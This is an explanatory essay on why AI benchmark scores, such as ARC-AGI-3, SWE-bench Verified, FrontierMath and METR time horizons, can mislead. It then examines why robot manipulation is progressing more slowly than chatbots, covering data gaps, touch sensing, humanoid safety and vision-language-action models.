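OpenAI had run into this problem in July, when it investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI then switched on two settings that it uses in ChatGPT, one that keeps the reasoning and another, called compaction,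 that summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it writes. A second harness, the Provider Adapter, adds OpenAI's memory features. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort, even with reasoning switched off. With the standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, and did twice as well with no reasoning (35.2%) as with low effort (17.5%). This may be because a model without private reasoning works through more of the problem in its visible notes, which the standard harness keeps.

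After the launch, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects this comparison and admits that TNW's own coverage had made it. But the headline overstates the harness's role, because Astra played far better than Sol on either harness. On the standard harness, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in under two months. With memory settings much like Astra's, Sol had scored only 38.3%, though on the public games rather than the hidden ones.

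Chollet's own rule supports using the higher score. He rejects harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The distinction matters because researchers working with Duke University found that, with a hand-crafted harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the researchers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Retained reasoning gives no such help with a particular game. Human players also remember their earlier thoughts, so removing a model's earlier reasoning makes the comparison with people worse.

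ARC Prize still publishes both scores. The standard harness is the same for every company's model, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it too.

In April, Chollet said that any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. ARC Prize took the same view of Astra, calling it "a noticeable step-function change" in model capabilities but adding that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed rules and definite goals, whereas much of what people learn to do has neither.

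ARC Prize also acknowledged that it had wrongly expected even an AI that solved the games to need many more actions than a person. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This baseline was the median player among those who finished the level, which is easier to beat than the second-best of ten.

ARC Prize said at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it would be a bit unfair to accuse Chollet of moving the goalposts by replacing each test as models mastered it. But a series designed this way can only find gaps in what models can do. Even if models pass every version, Chollet can always suspect that the next one will expose a gap.

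The test also leaves out much of his formula. Nobody can fill in the terms for priors and experience, because nobody knows how much of Astra's pretraining was relevant to the games. The test also counts actions rather than computation. Astra's 99.9% score cost nearly $19,000, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the series, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

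*Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025) claimed that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". Astra's score does not refute this, because the claim was about scaling alone and Astra also had extensive reinforcement learning. The score does show that models built on pretraining can get past that plateau, at least in games.

### Leaked answers and faulty questions

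Psychologists say a test lacks construct validity when it doesn't measure what it claims to. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) applies this idea to AI: users care whether a system can do mathematics, and a score on a mathematics benchmark matters only as evidence of that. Scores can mislead because the answers were in the model's training data, because the official answers are wrong, or because a company published only its best results. Some models also do much worse when an examiner rewords a question or changes the names in it.

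SWE-bench Verified had two of these faults. It consists of 500 bug reports and similar requests from public software projects, and a model solves one if its fix passes a set of automated tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models most often failed. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that rejected correct fixes. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

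Tests that reject correct repairs should lower scores, and memory of the original repairs should raise them, but the two faults also interact. If a test accepts only a repair that uses the original programmer's function name, a competent programmer who hasn't seen that repair will fail, while a model that remembers it will pass. Near the top of the scale, a rising score may therefore reflect better memory of the projects more than better programming. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

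In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. The corrections addressed errors in 42% of the problems and reduced the hardest level, Tier 4, from 50 problems to 43. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting 98% for Astra, which later solved the one remaining problem, and Epoch declared the level saturated.

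The corrections explain little of that rise. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect mathematician would still have scored 58%, far above 5%. Leaked answers are a more serious possibility, because OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems. The open problems that Astra and other OpenAI models have since solved are better evidence of mathematical ability.

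Yet the same model that scored 98% on FrontierMath's Tier 4 solved only 2 of the 68 open Erdős problems on its first attempts. Both tests contain hard mathematics, but someone already knew how to solve the FrontierMath problems and the model only had to give the answer, whereas the Erdős problems required a new proof in Lean. The 98% score was therefore a poor guide to the model's ability to do research.

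One remedy for the faults of individual benchmarks is to combine many of them, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, so that the faults partly cancel out. Kearns warns that this is harder than it seems. When he applied psychologists' methods for analysing human intelligence to a large set of model results, the main "general ability" he found was mostly a proxy for model size. Combining scores also can't remove a fault that all the benchmarks share, and nearly all of them consist of tasks that someone can mark quickly.

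### How long a task can a model complete?

To measure an agent's time horizon, METR has skilled people do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each one takes. Agents then try the same tasks. METR fits an S-shaped curve that gives an agent's chance of success at each task length, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is one half. Task length is the time a person takes, so an agent with a four-hour horizon might complete or fail a four-hour task in ten minutes.

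In METR's figures from January 2026, the 50% horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every three months since 2024. By May, METR had put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", but warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

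Gary Marcus objects to METR's use of a 50% success rate in its time horizons. Few employers would keep an assistant who failed half of the time, so a 50% horizon is little guide to what anyone could safely delegate. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, and comparing the two gives an idea of how much the choice of success rate matters.

If an agent has the same small chance of failing in every minute of a task, its chance of success after t minutes is e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate. Its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is 0.693/λ, and its 80% horizon is 0.223/λ. The 80% horizon should therefore be 32% of the 50% horizon, whatever the failure rate. METR's first estimate of the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes. A constant failure rate would imply an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes, or 9% of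 the 50% horizon.

| Chance of success | Task length at a constant failure rate | Task length on an S-shaped curve through METR's two figures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 93 min | 27 min |
| 95% | 21 min | about 2 min |

The "2 minutes" in the last row of the right-hand column is only a rough estimate, because it extrapolates well beyond the two measurements. The estimate still supports Marcus's point. Someone who needs an agent to succeed 19 times in 20 can delegate much less than the headline figure suggests.

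The same curve is more favourable to Opus 4.5 on long tasks. It predicts a 31% success rate on tasks of about 19 hours, four times the model's 50% horizon, whereas a constant failure rate would give only 6%. The slow decline suggests that length is only part of what makes a task hard for a model. Opus 4.5 failed some short tasks and completed some very long ones, which fits the common complaint that a model's abilities are uneven. It does not fit well with the constant chance of failure per minute that Toby Ord found in METR's earlier results.

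The 80% figure of 27 minutes is unreliable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a slight change in an agent's success rate can greatly change an 80% horizon in that range. Fithian also concludes that raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If so, the most recent doublings represent larger gains in ability than the early ones did.

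A 50% horizon is also more practical to measure than a 99% one. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need hundreds of tasks with almost no mistakes in them, because a few faulty tasks would keep even a perfect agent below 99%. Even the 50% figure is very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which cut its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

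METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", and the update includes longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

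Reinforcement learning may explain this weakness. Developers use it mostly where a computer can check the result, so they may be improving the abilities that benchmarks can measure faster than the others. Sayash Kapoor, a proponent of the "normal technology" view, told the magazine that he wasn't surprised by the poor results on open-ended tasks.

### Trials on real work

METR has also measured whether AI helps people with their own work. In 2025 it recruited 16 experienced programmers, who chose 246 tasks from software projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI tools. The programmers expected the tools to save them 24% of their time, but they took 19% longer with the tools. Afterwards they still believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

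The models involved are long out of date. In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, programmers from the original group took about 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, which was also compatible with no effect. METR suspected that these results understated the time saved. AI tools had become good enough that many participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without them. This made a randomised trial harder to run and excluded some of the work where AI helped most.

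Later evidence supports the finding about self-assessment better than the one about speed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed isn't the same as the company's. METR itself estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It warned that even this might exaggerate the real improvement, because the index it used covers tasks that are easy to check.

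The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video and game design. Human evaluators, rather than automatic checks, compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. At the launch in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on six projects (2.5%). A low score was likely because the projects were long, with a median of over 11 hours. But time horizons on METR's software tasks were already a few hours, and most people would have guessed a higher score from them. The figure is a year old and predates GPT-5.6, Astra and Mythos, so it doesn't show what agents can do now.

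Kirgis and colleagues came closer to testing research ability in *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended much the same way. Two papers is a very small sample, and the judges may have favoured their own approach. Still, METR's judgment tasks had shown the same split between good engineering and unconvincing research in November.

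In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that such evidence should replace the famous charts. He says data from inside OpenAI and Google show that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart implies. The length of tasks that AI could complete with 80% success in OpenAI's internal work also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted.

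Naam's data come from the setting that matters, but they have a selection problem because staff decide which tasks to give the AI. If staff hand over vaguer and more difficult work as the models improve, the measured horizon will grow more slowly than the models' ability. METR's fixed set of tasks avoids this problem but leaves out most of the messiness of real work. Both measurements may be right about different things, but Naam's is more relevant to predicting how fast AI will speed up research.

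### From a score to an ability

In a 2025 post, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Chollet wrote that failing ARC-AGI-1 signifies "a near-total inability to adapt or problem-solve in unfamiliar situations". He thought passing it showed only that a system had some ability to do so.

He was right to be modest about what passing a benchmark shows, but he should have been more cautious about what failing one shows. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 when, according to OpenAI, it had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in graph theory. Much of the failure came from the harness. Apple's researchers made a similar mistake when they counted unsolvable river-crossing puzzles as failures of reasoning. Before concluding that a model lacks an ability, testers should check the questions and give the model the memory it would have in ordinary use. If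 it still fails, that is good evidence about that model but much weaker evidence about the whole approach, because the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.37% in March 2026 and models from three companies had passed 97% by November.

A pass is most informative when the model also does well on different tests of the same ability. GPT-6.2 scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which players have to infer the goal without instructions. But Zvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems yet often can't work out what its user wants, and that most of the feedback was negative. This is one blogger's summary of users' impressions, not a measurement. Both reports could be true, because a user's goal can be harder to infer than a game's. Each game has a single fixed goal, and the player finds out on reaching it. Someone who asks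 an assistant to shorten a report may forget to mention the paragraph they care about most, and may not notice until the next day that the assistant cut it.

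## Why do many roboticists expect robots to improve more slowly than chatbots?

Nearly every test described so far takes place on a screen. Progress with physical objects has been slower. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, examined what robots could do without a person in control. Robots were already delivering food and carrying goods around warehouses, but they did most kinds of handling and assembly only in laboratories. No robot could put together flat-pack furniture. In the nearest attempt, a robot held planks in position while a person drove in the screws.

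### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. *Embodied intelligence in 2026* paraphrases him as saying that it is fairly easy to get a computer to do well on intelligence tests or play checkers, but very hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox.

Moravec used evolution to explain why seeing and moving are harder to automate than abstract reasoning. Natural selection has worked on these abilities for hundreds of millions of years, so people use them without noticing how hard they are. Abstract reasoning evolved recently and still takes effort.

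How long ago a skill evolved doesn't fully explain how hard it is to automate. Sight is far older than language, but neural networks got good at labelling photographs in 2012, about a decade before they could hold a conversation. Legs are older than skilful hands, but by 2025 humanoid robots could do backflips and still couldn't button a shirt. That contrast comes up in *Ken Goldberg* (2025), an interview with the Berkeley roboticist by the automation trade association A3.

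Goldberg suggests a different reason, the supply of data. Engineers can simulate a foot hitting the ground accurately enough for a robot to learn to walk inside a computer, but they can't yet do this for fingers rotating a pencil. Enormous quantities of text and photographs were already on the internet. Machines seem to have acquired each skill once developers had plenty of real or simulated data for it, whatever the skill's evolutionary age, so although Moravec's paradox is a useful observation, the supply of data probably explains more.

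### A hundred thousand years of data

Goldberg (2025) estimated the size of the shortage in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, an editorial in *Science Robotics*. He used a method from Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence, a company that builds general-purpose robot models. Black compared the hours a person would need to read a language model's training data with the hours human operators had spent steering a robot.

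In the A3 interview, Goldberg said that the training data for Qwen, a large vision-language model, would take about 1.2 billion hours to read, while Physical Intelligence had collected 10,000 hours of robot data. That is a 120,000-fold difference, and since 10,000 hours is a little over a year of continuous running, Goldberg describes it as roughly 100,000 years of data compared with one.

Reading the 36 trillion tokens used to train Qwen 3 would take a person about 1.5 billion hours, assuming 300 words a minute and 1.3 tokens a word, as *The Scale of Robot Training* does (Sawtell-Rickson, 2026).

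Goldberg adds that, at current rates of collection, a general-purpose robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT will be available in 100,000 years. The figure conveys the size of the data gap well but is a poor forecast, because it assumes that the world's robots will keep producing only one year of data per year. Ambi Robotics, a package-sorting company that Goldberg co-founded, had already collected 200,000 robot-hours, according to the abstract of his talk *Igniting the Real Robot Revolution Requires Closing the “Data Gap”* (2025). That is about 23 years of continuous running, which Ambi collected in only four years. A fleet of 10,000 robots running without pause would collect 100,000 years of data in ten years.

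Roboticists are short of varied data, which a count of hours doesn't measure. Enough robots already exist to supply the hours. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, a post on a robotics newsletter, notes that factories had over four million robot arms in 2023. Together they run for 100,000 robot-years every nine days. But recordings of them would be of little use for training a general-purpose robot, because a welding arm makes the same few movements all day.

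It's also unclear why an hour of reading should equal an hour of folding towels. Other units give very different gaps:

| Comparison | Language or multimodal model | Robot | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours, Physical Intelligence in 2024 | 1.2 billion | 10,000 | 120,000 |
| Hours, Ambi in 2025 | 1.2 billion | 200,000 | 6,000 |
| Hours, Generalist AI in 2026 | 1.2 billion | 500,000 | 2,400 |
| Tokens, Ambi's PRIME-1 model | 36 trillion (Qwen 3) | 1 trillion | 36 |
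| Sergey Levine's estimate for Physical Intelligence | Multimodal training sets | The company's robot data | 10 to 100 |

Generalist AI's hours of data come from people wearing instrumented pincers, so they aren't strictly robot data. The trillion tokens come from Ambi Robotics, which trained PRIME-1 on 20 million images. That is 50,000 tokens per image, so the total probably includes repeated passes over the same images. *The Data Pyramid in Robotics*, by the investment firm Wing, quotes the estimate that Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, gave in a podcast. Wing adds that thirty frames of a gripper moving slowly towards a cup contain much less information than thirty tokens of text. This is a good reason to distrust the small ratios. The repetitiveness of video similarly complicates LeCun's comparison between what a child sees and a text corpus.

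Nobody has shown that a robot needs as much data as a chatbot. Qwen's training data cover chemistry and tax law in dozens of languages, which a robot doesn't need to load a dishwasher. But Goldberg points out that a robot's output is harder to learn. A language model picks the next token from a fixed list, whereas a robot has to choose a position and orientation in three dimensions for each hand, many times a second. A robot could need far less than 100,000 years of data, or more.

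### Four sources of robot data

Goldberg discusses four ways to get more data. The most direct is teleoperation, which yields camera images matched to the angle of every joint. It is slow, and he compares it to puppetry, but it has become cheaper. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* credits much of this drop in cost to two research projects. ALOHA used low-cost arms, so a mobile kit with four of them costs a little over $30,000, about what one research arm used to cost. UMI let people record demonstrations with a hand-held gripper, without a robot.

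Simulation is cheaper still, but Goldberg considers it unreliable for manipulation. When a gripper holds a glass, the outcome depends on tiny deformations and surface friction that nobody can measure exactly, and an error of less than a millimetre can make the robot drop the glass. However, Satish, Mahler and Goldberg say in *PRIME-1* that Goldberg's own company, Ambi, had used simulation since 2018 to train robots to grasp a huge variety of items, and had put over 80 sorting machines to work. Mistakes matter less with packages, and Goldberg says that Ambi's robots drop one a few times an hour.

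Internet video is the third source. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of footage, or roughly 300 million hours. That is probably far too low, since Wing says people add about that much to the site each year. Goldberg's main objection, which applies to any amount of footage, is that video is two-dimensional and software can't recover the exact path of a finger through space from it. Video also doesn't record what the person's muscles were doing.

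Goldberg prefers the fourth source, robots that already do paid work. General-purpose robots can't supply this data because they don't exist yet, so he proposes starting with narrow jobs in which the objects vary but the surroundings don't. The data these robots record improves their work and helps engineers teach them related skills, a process he calls a data flywheel. Ambi, for example, went from sorting packages to stacking them.

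To get robots good enough for a paying customer, he wants companies to combine learning with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering". In such a system, a neural network might look at a heap of packages and pick the best place to grip. From there, engineers can use methods that they understand fully:

1. Inverse kinematics calculates the joint angles that would put the gripper at the chosen spot.
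2. A motion planner finds a path there that avoids collisions.
3. A feedback controller measures how far each joint is from its target and corrects the motor many times a second.

If the robot misses, an engineer can find the module that failed and repair only that module. With a single network that turns images into movements, the engineer mostly has to collect more examples and train again. Goldberg accepts Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" and expects pure learning to win eventually, but he argues that engineering gets useful robots into service sooner. He has a commercial interest in that approach through Ambi.

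Roboticists disagree about this. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025), in the same issue of Science Robotics, describes a debate that Goldberg moderated at a conference in Atlanta in May 2025. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake argued in favour of data. Rus said that equations work in controlled settings but fail outside them, and that nobody can write down the physics of folding laundry. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers used to program by hand.

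Aude Billard replied that real-world data are scarce and conditions vary endlessly, so a robot that relies only on data will be brittle. Leslie Kaelbling thought that dangerous jobs need something better than trial and error, because a system without a model may work for a while and then suddenly fail. Animesh Garg wanted both data and models, and cited robots that learned from raw data and then struggled with rare cases that a physics-based model could have anticipated.

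Tedrake also said that solving robotics "may take decades" and would probably need both data and models. He and Goldberg disagree more about the method than about the speed.

The newsletter post on a "robot GPT" is more hopeful. It sets a target of 2 trillion useful tokens, the amount used to train the language model Llama 2, and assumes a robot produces ten tokens a second. One robot would then need about 6,300 years, which the post raises to 70,000 to allow for idle time and dull footage. A thousand robots would cut that to 70 years. The post then divides by ten for simulated data and by ten again for human video, which gives 0.7 years.

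The last step is a mistake. Ten hours of simulation and ten of human video for each robot-hour make 21 hours, which cuts 70 years to 3.3 rather than to 0.7. That's still quick for a project estimated in the post to cost about a billion dollars. The weaker assumption is that simulation and human video can substitute for robot data at all. By the post's own account, this fails if the hard part is the contact between gripper and object.

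### The sense of touch

Rus's volunteers wear sensors that record the pressure on their fingertips while they chop vegetables. Rodney Brooks, who has built robots for decades and sold thousands of them to factories, thinks that companies mostly leave out such touch data and that no amount of video will replace it. He argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that in three fields where learning from data succeeded, engineers had prepared the signal first.

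Speech recognition software cuts the microphone signal into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds and splits each into frequency bands. Telephone engineers had already worked out which parts of the signal a listener needs. Image recognition software arranges the pixels in a grid, and the network applies the same small filters across the whole grid, a design that goes back to studies of vision in cats and monkeys. Language models receive text that a tokenizer has broken into meaningful pieces, and writing is itself a technology for storing speech.

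People can record sounds, pictures and words, send them elsewhere and replay them to someone who understands them, but nobody can do this with touch. Brooks thinks it's "probably dumb" to expect a machine to learn dexterity from data that leave out touch.

He has good evidence that human hands depend on touch. The hairless skin of one hand contains about 17,000 pressure receptors, with around 1,000 at each fingertip, and other nerve endings detect slipping and stretching. Muscles and tendons also sense force. In one video from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In a second video, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fails several times to pick up a match, fumbles to turn it round, and takes four times as long.

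The humanoid robot makers Figure and Tesla had said they would train their robots mainly on video of people doing chores. Brooks concludes that humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years from their first profitable use.

His history is a bit selective. Later vision networks dropped the small filters and still did well when trained on enough images, and some speech models learn from the raw sound wave, so the engineered front end may have been convenient rather than necessary. His point about recording is harder to rebut, because a network can't learn from information that nobody captured. But whether video lacks the necessary information depends on the task.

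Teleoperation can test whether camera images contain enough information for a task without touch. If a person who sees only the images and feels nothing can steer a robot's gripper to put a key in a lock, then the images contain enough information for that task.

Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, proposed a "robot Olympics" of everyday chores that he thought would be too hard for robots without touch. Physical Intelligence's robots then did several of them without force sensors, including two that he had expected to require force sensing, turning a key and spreading peanut butter. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it in months*, Holson says he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do by vision alone.

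Saying that the robots "beat" the Olympic tasks overstates the result. Rivière and Denain report that they succeeded in about 52% of attempts, with up to nine hours of practice data for most tasks. The robot with the key took five times as long as a person. It also turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks.

So Brooks was probably wrong that vision-only robots couldn't learn such tasks, and right that they don't yet do them well. The match videos are consistent with this. The woman lit the match even though she'd had no practice at working without feeling. She was four times slower than normal, but that is typical for a robot, and Rivière and Denain don't consider speed the main obstacle, since a robot can work while its owner is out. When a reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently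 and has a job, Brooks answered that her dexterity was far below what a factory or a nursing home needs. His best example of a task that requires touch is reaching into the pocket of a bag to find the right object, because a camera can't see inside.

Some laboratories are trying to record touch. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT that holds a robot hand parallel to a person's hand, about ten centimetres away. The person moves the robot's fingers with their own and feels some of the resistance at the joints, while sensors in the robot's fingers and palm record the contact. The recordings pair each movement with the contact it produced, but they don't include the forces in the person's arm.

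### Falling robots

Brooks also objects that walking robots are dangerous when they fall. People have springy legs that store energy in the tendons and return it on the next step. Today's humanoids have stiff legs and keep their balance by driving powerful motors hard whenever they start to tip. The feet push the extra energy into the ground if the robot stays up, but if it falls, its legs are still moving fast and can injure anyone they hit.

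Humanoid robots that seem safe when small can be dangerous at full size. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, has 2³ = 8 times the mass, and Brooks expects it to need eight times the energy to balance. If it falls, it lands with about 16 times the energy, because its weight also drops from twice the height. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-sized walking robot, and doesn't expect such robots to be certified for spaces shared with people until someone invents a safer design.

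Someone from Agility Robotics, which makes a humanoid called Digit, replied under the essay that factories can keep robots in fenced-off areas, as they do with other industrial machines. The company was planning to have a version within 24 months that could work safely outside the fence, but Brooks told readers not to expect it that soon.

This argument applies mainly to robots with legs. Wheels and a wide base remove most of the danger on flat floors, and Brooks's company sells wheeled warehouse robots. He predicts that manufacturers will put wheels on their "humanoids" and still call them that.

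### How a vision-language-action model works

The optimists mostly put their hopes in vision-language-action models. Thanks to their pretraining on images and text, these don't need robot data to find out what a sock looks like. Training on robot data then goes roughly like this:

1. An engineer takes one moment from a recording. The example contains the image from each camera, the positions of the joints, a written instruction and the movements the operator made next, often over 50 to 100 time steps.
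2. The vision-language part turns the images and the instruction into vectors.
3. A second network takes these vectors and the joint positions, and predicts the whole sequence of movements.
4. The training algorithm compares the prediction with what the operator did and adjusts the parameters.

In use, the robot carries out some of the predicted movements, takes new pictures and predicts again.

Step 3 has the same averaging problem as predicting pixels. If half of the operators reached round a vase on the left and half on the right, a network that minimises its average error will steer between the two paths and hit the vase. Developers avoid this by having the network build a movement out of random noise. In one common version, training mixes the operator's movements A with noise ε, giving x = tA + (1 − t)ε for a random t between 0 and 1. The network is given x and t, and learns to output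 A − ε, the direction from the noise to the real movement. When the robot is working, it starts from pure noise and follows the network's directions in, say, ten small steps. Depending on the starting noise, the resulting movement passes the vase on the left or the right, and rarely goes down the middle.

Anthropic found that language models did far better at manipulation when they could call on a vision-language-action model than when they controlled the robot directly. But the combination usually did worse than the vision-language-action model alone, because the language model interfered at the wrong moments. The strongest language models did help with tasks that the vision-language-action model couldn't do by itself.

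### Learning from people's hands

Because these models accept many kinds of data, developers can train them on recordings of people. Nvidia's EgoScale system learned from 21,000 hours of first-person video with hand tracking. According to the software company Daft, it then needed only 50 hours of motion capture and 4 hours of teleoperation. Such collections are growing fast. *Teleoperation Data Is The Wrong Unit Of Scale for Physical AI* lists an 829-hour collection from Apple and a 100,000-hour collection that Build AI recorded with 14,228 industrial workers.

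Head cameras and hand tracking partly address Goldberg's complaint about flat video because they record where the fingers go, but they don't address Brooks's objection because the recordings still omit force.

As a compromise, Generalist AI has people wear pincers that record small movements and video while they do ordinary manual tasks. By April 2026 the company claimed to have over half a million hours of this data, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. That is 50 times the 10,000 hours that Goldberg started from less than two years earlier. Another 50-fold increase would reduce the gap in hours to about 50-fold. It is unclear whether pincer data would teach a robot with fingers as well as robot data would.

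### Does more data make better robots?

The number of hours of training data matters only if robots improve as it grows. Generalist AI said in November 2025 that giving its GEN-0 model more pretraining data and computation improved its performance after later training on specific tasks. Ambi Robotics reports "clear scaling laws" for PRIME-1 in its warehouses. Both companies sell robot systems and tested their own models.

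In 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones, Toyota's research institute compared a fine-tuned pretrained model with models each trained for a single task. The pretrained model did as well or better on nearly every task, according to Rivière and Denain. In OpenDriveLab's *Open-sourcing GO-1*, a model pretrained on only one type of robot learned to fold cloth on other types from fewer than 200 demonstrations. It also improved faster during fine-tuning than models pretrained on many types. This suggests that each new robot may not need its own 100,000 years of data.

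Fu (2026) writes in a Berkeley doctoral thesis, *Towards Efficient and Scalable Robot Learning*, that robots "do not yet benefit from the same scaling paradigm" as language models. Goldberg chaired the thesis committee, so Fu's opinion isn't entirely independent of Goldberg's, but Jim Fan of Nvidia, who is much more optimistic about robot data, was also a member.

Robots could also follow a scaling law but improve too slowly for it to help. Physical Intelligence's robots failed about 48% of the time on the Olympic tasks, and an owner might tolerate 1%. If the failure rate fell with data only as fast as the excess loss does in language models, with an exponent of about 0.35, reaching 1% would take more than 60,000 times as much data. There's no strong reason to expect that exponent for robots, and practice on a specific task can cut failures with much less data. But if a company announces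 a scaling law without saying how fast task success improves with data, its customers can't tell how long they'll have to wait for reliable robots.

The success rates reported so far depend heavily on the task and on who did the measuring:

| Task | Success rate | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| GEN-1's tasks, such as folding boxes | 99% | Generalist AI |
| Plugging connectors into battery packs | 99% | CATL, in its own factory |
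| Sorting packages for an hour, at a quarter of human speed | about 95% | Figure, in an uncut video |
| Robot Olympics chores | about 52% | Physical Intelligence |
| Household tasks | about 12% | Stanford's AI Index |

The Stanford figure, from *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026), is the lowest in the table and the only one that doesn't come from a company reporting on its own robots. But household tasks are also the most varied, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from favourable tests and how much from easier work.

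Independent testing is hard to organise. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* describes RoboArena, which uses volunteers' comparisons of pairs of robot models to produce a chess-style ranking. The ranking shows which models are better than others, but not whether even the best one performs well. Some teams have signed up as testers and then left many of their assigned comparisons unfinished, according to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*.

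Rivière and Denain think the bigger problem is getting robots to handle new objects and places, which most demonstrations don't test. They cite Physical Intelligence's laundry folding and tidying as an exception, because it worked in homes the robots had never seen. If robots can do the same with other chores, that will matter more than another 99% success rate at a familiar table.

Even with a good scaling law, robots practise more slowly than language models. A language model can attempt a maths problem thousands of times in parallel while a program marks the answers. A robot that knocks over a cup has to wait for someone to put it back. Robots also learn very little by trial and error until they succeed at least some of the time. Understanding AI's *robot startups are trying everything* describes an older experiment in which a robot model learned to use a hammer in about six hours after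 seeing human demonstrations, almost ten times faster than without them. Physical Intelligence's π*0.6 also learns partly from its own attempts. The company's staff say in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that such models are "starting to become deployable".

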